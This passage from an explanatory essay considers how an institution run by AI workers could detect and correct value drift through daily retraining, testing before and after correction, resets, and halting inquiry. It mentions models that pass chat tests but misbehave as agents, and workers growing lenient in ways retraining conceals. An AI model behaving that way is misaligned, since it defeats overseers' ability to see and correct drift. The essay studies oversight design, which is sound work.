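If the agency updates its workers' weights and can't reliably detect drift, it might correct the workers regularly, even when no test has found drift. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a small amount of character training, which reinforces a model's intended personality and values, every day before the model goes back to work. The idea builds on the fast release cycle of Cursor's Composer, although Jackson and colleagues don't describe any character training in that cycle.

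There is some evidence that a small amount of safety material can limit the drift caused by further training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models that were trained further on 60,000 samples of educational material about chemistry, which is close to what a chemical weapons agency would need. Their scores on tests of values fell, and the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. When the team mixed in 3,000 safety examples from the models' earlier training, less than 5% of the total material, the rate was again about 2% and most of the other damage disappeared.

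In that experiment, the models saw the safety examples alongside the chemistry, whereas a daily correction would come after the damage. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports that, in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, later training can also restore safety that fine-tuning has weakened. *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found that safety training survived later training for helpfulness in agents that use tools over many steps, so sometimes there may be little to repair.

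These results mostly concern safety as developers measure it today. Retraining may also fix only the behavior its examples cover. After further safety training, the model in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved as an agent. Examples about nerve gas might therefore do little to correct a worker that has become lenient about magnetic pulses.

Daily correction could also hide a growing problem. If the agency's reward system makes workers more lenient every day and retraining reverses the visible part every night, they will pass each morning's test. The agency should therefore test its workers both before and after retraining. A steady gap between the two results would show that something in the job was making them drift.

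### Stopping the world from changing

All of these procedures reduce the agency's ability to learn. The extreme alternative is to halt change, partly or wholly, so that there is less to learn. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution could avoid only the arguments that have already caused trouble, or it could stop all philosophical inquiry that might change its values. Values that would prove incoherent on reflection can stay stable as long as nobody reflects on them.

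Halting technological progress would be a further step against drift. The authors don't think purely technological progress is very likely to cause drift, but if the magnetic device were never invented, nobody would have to decide whether the charter covers it.

The weapons agency can't halt other people's research. It could only decline to study magnetic pulses itself, which would protect its values from whatever it might have learned, but the police would still have the device. To stop others from developing one, an institution would need something close to world dominance and a great deal of surveillance. It would also have to give up whatever else the research might have produced, such as treatments for nerve disease.

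Stagnation is dangerous over very long periods too. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century. If that risk stayed constant, the cumulative risk over a million years would be 63%. An AI institution should be hardier than humanity, since it can't catch biological diseases and could run on nuclear power while dust from an asteroid impact or a large volcanic eruption blocked the sun. But it would need to build the power plants, and preferably asteroid defences, before it stopped developing technology.

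Continued reflection could expose a civilisation to a "viral" value system, one that spreads well and traps whoever adopts it. *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats*, a memo from January 2024, considers how a civilisation could keep examining its values while avoiding such traps. It proposes a strong aversion to any value system that forbids further listening. This would let a civilisation consider some bad ideas without getting stuck in them, though the memo's author suspects that subtler traps would get past it. An institution that had halted philosophy would fail this test, because its own values would forbid further listening.

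### Resetting minds that may matter

Frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if an institution used them on human minds. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that AI systems might also matter morally, in which case an institution of this kind could be a moral catastrophe. They leave the question open, noting that what harms an AI may be very different from what harms a person, and that it may be possible to design systems that resets don't hurt. They describe the procedures partly because unscrupulous people might use them anyway.

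An agency that reset each of its 1,000 workers every ten days would carry out about 11 million resets in three centuries, and it would also have to start and stop its judges and test copies. The more thorough tests would put many copies through simulated crises, some lasting years.

The agency's procedures would also make it hard for such an institution to discover that it was doing wrong. If a worker concluded after long experience that the resets were cruel, its supervisors would compare this view with the original AI's. If the original did not share the view, the supervisors would have reason to treat it as drift and reset the worker.
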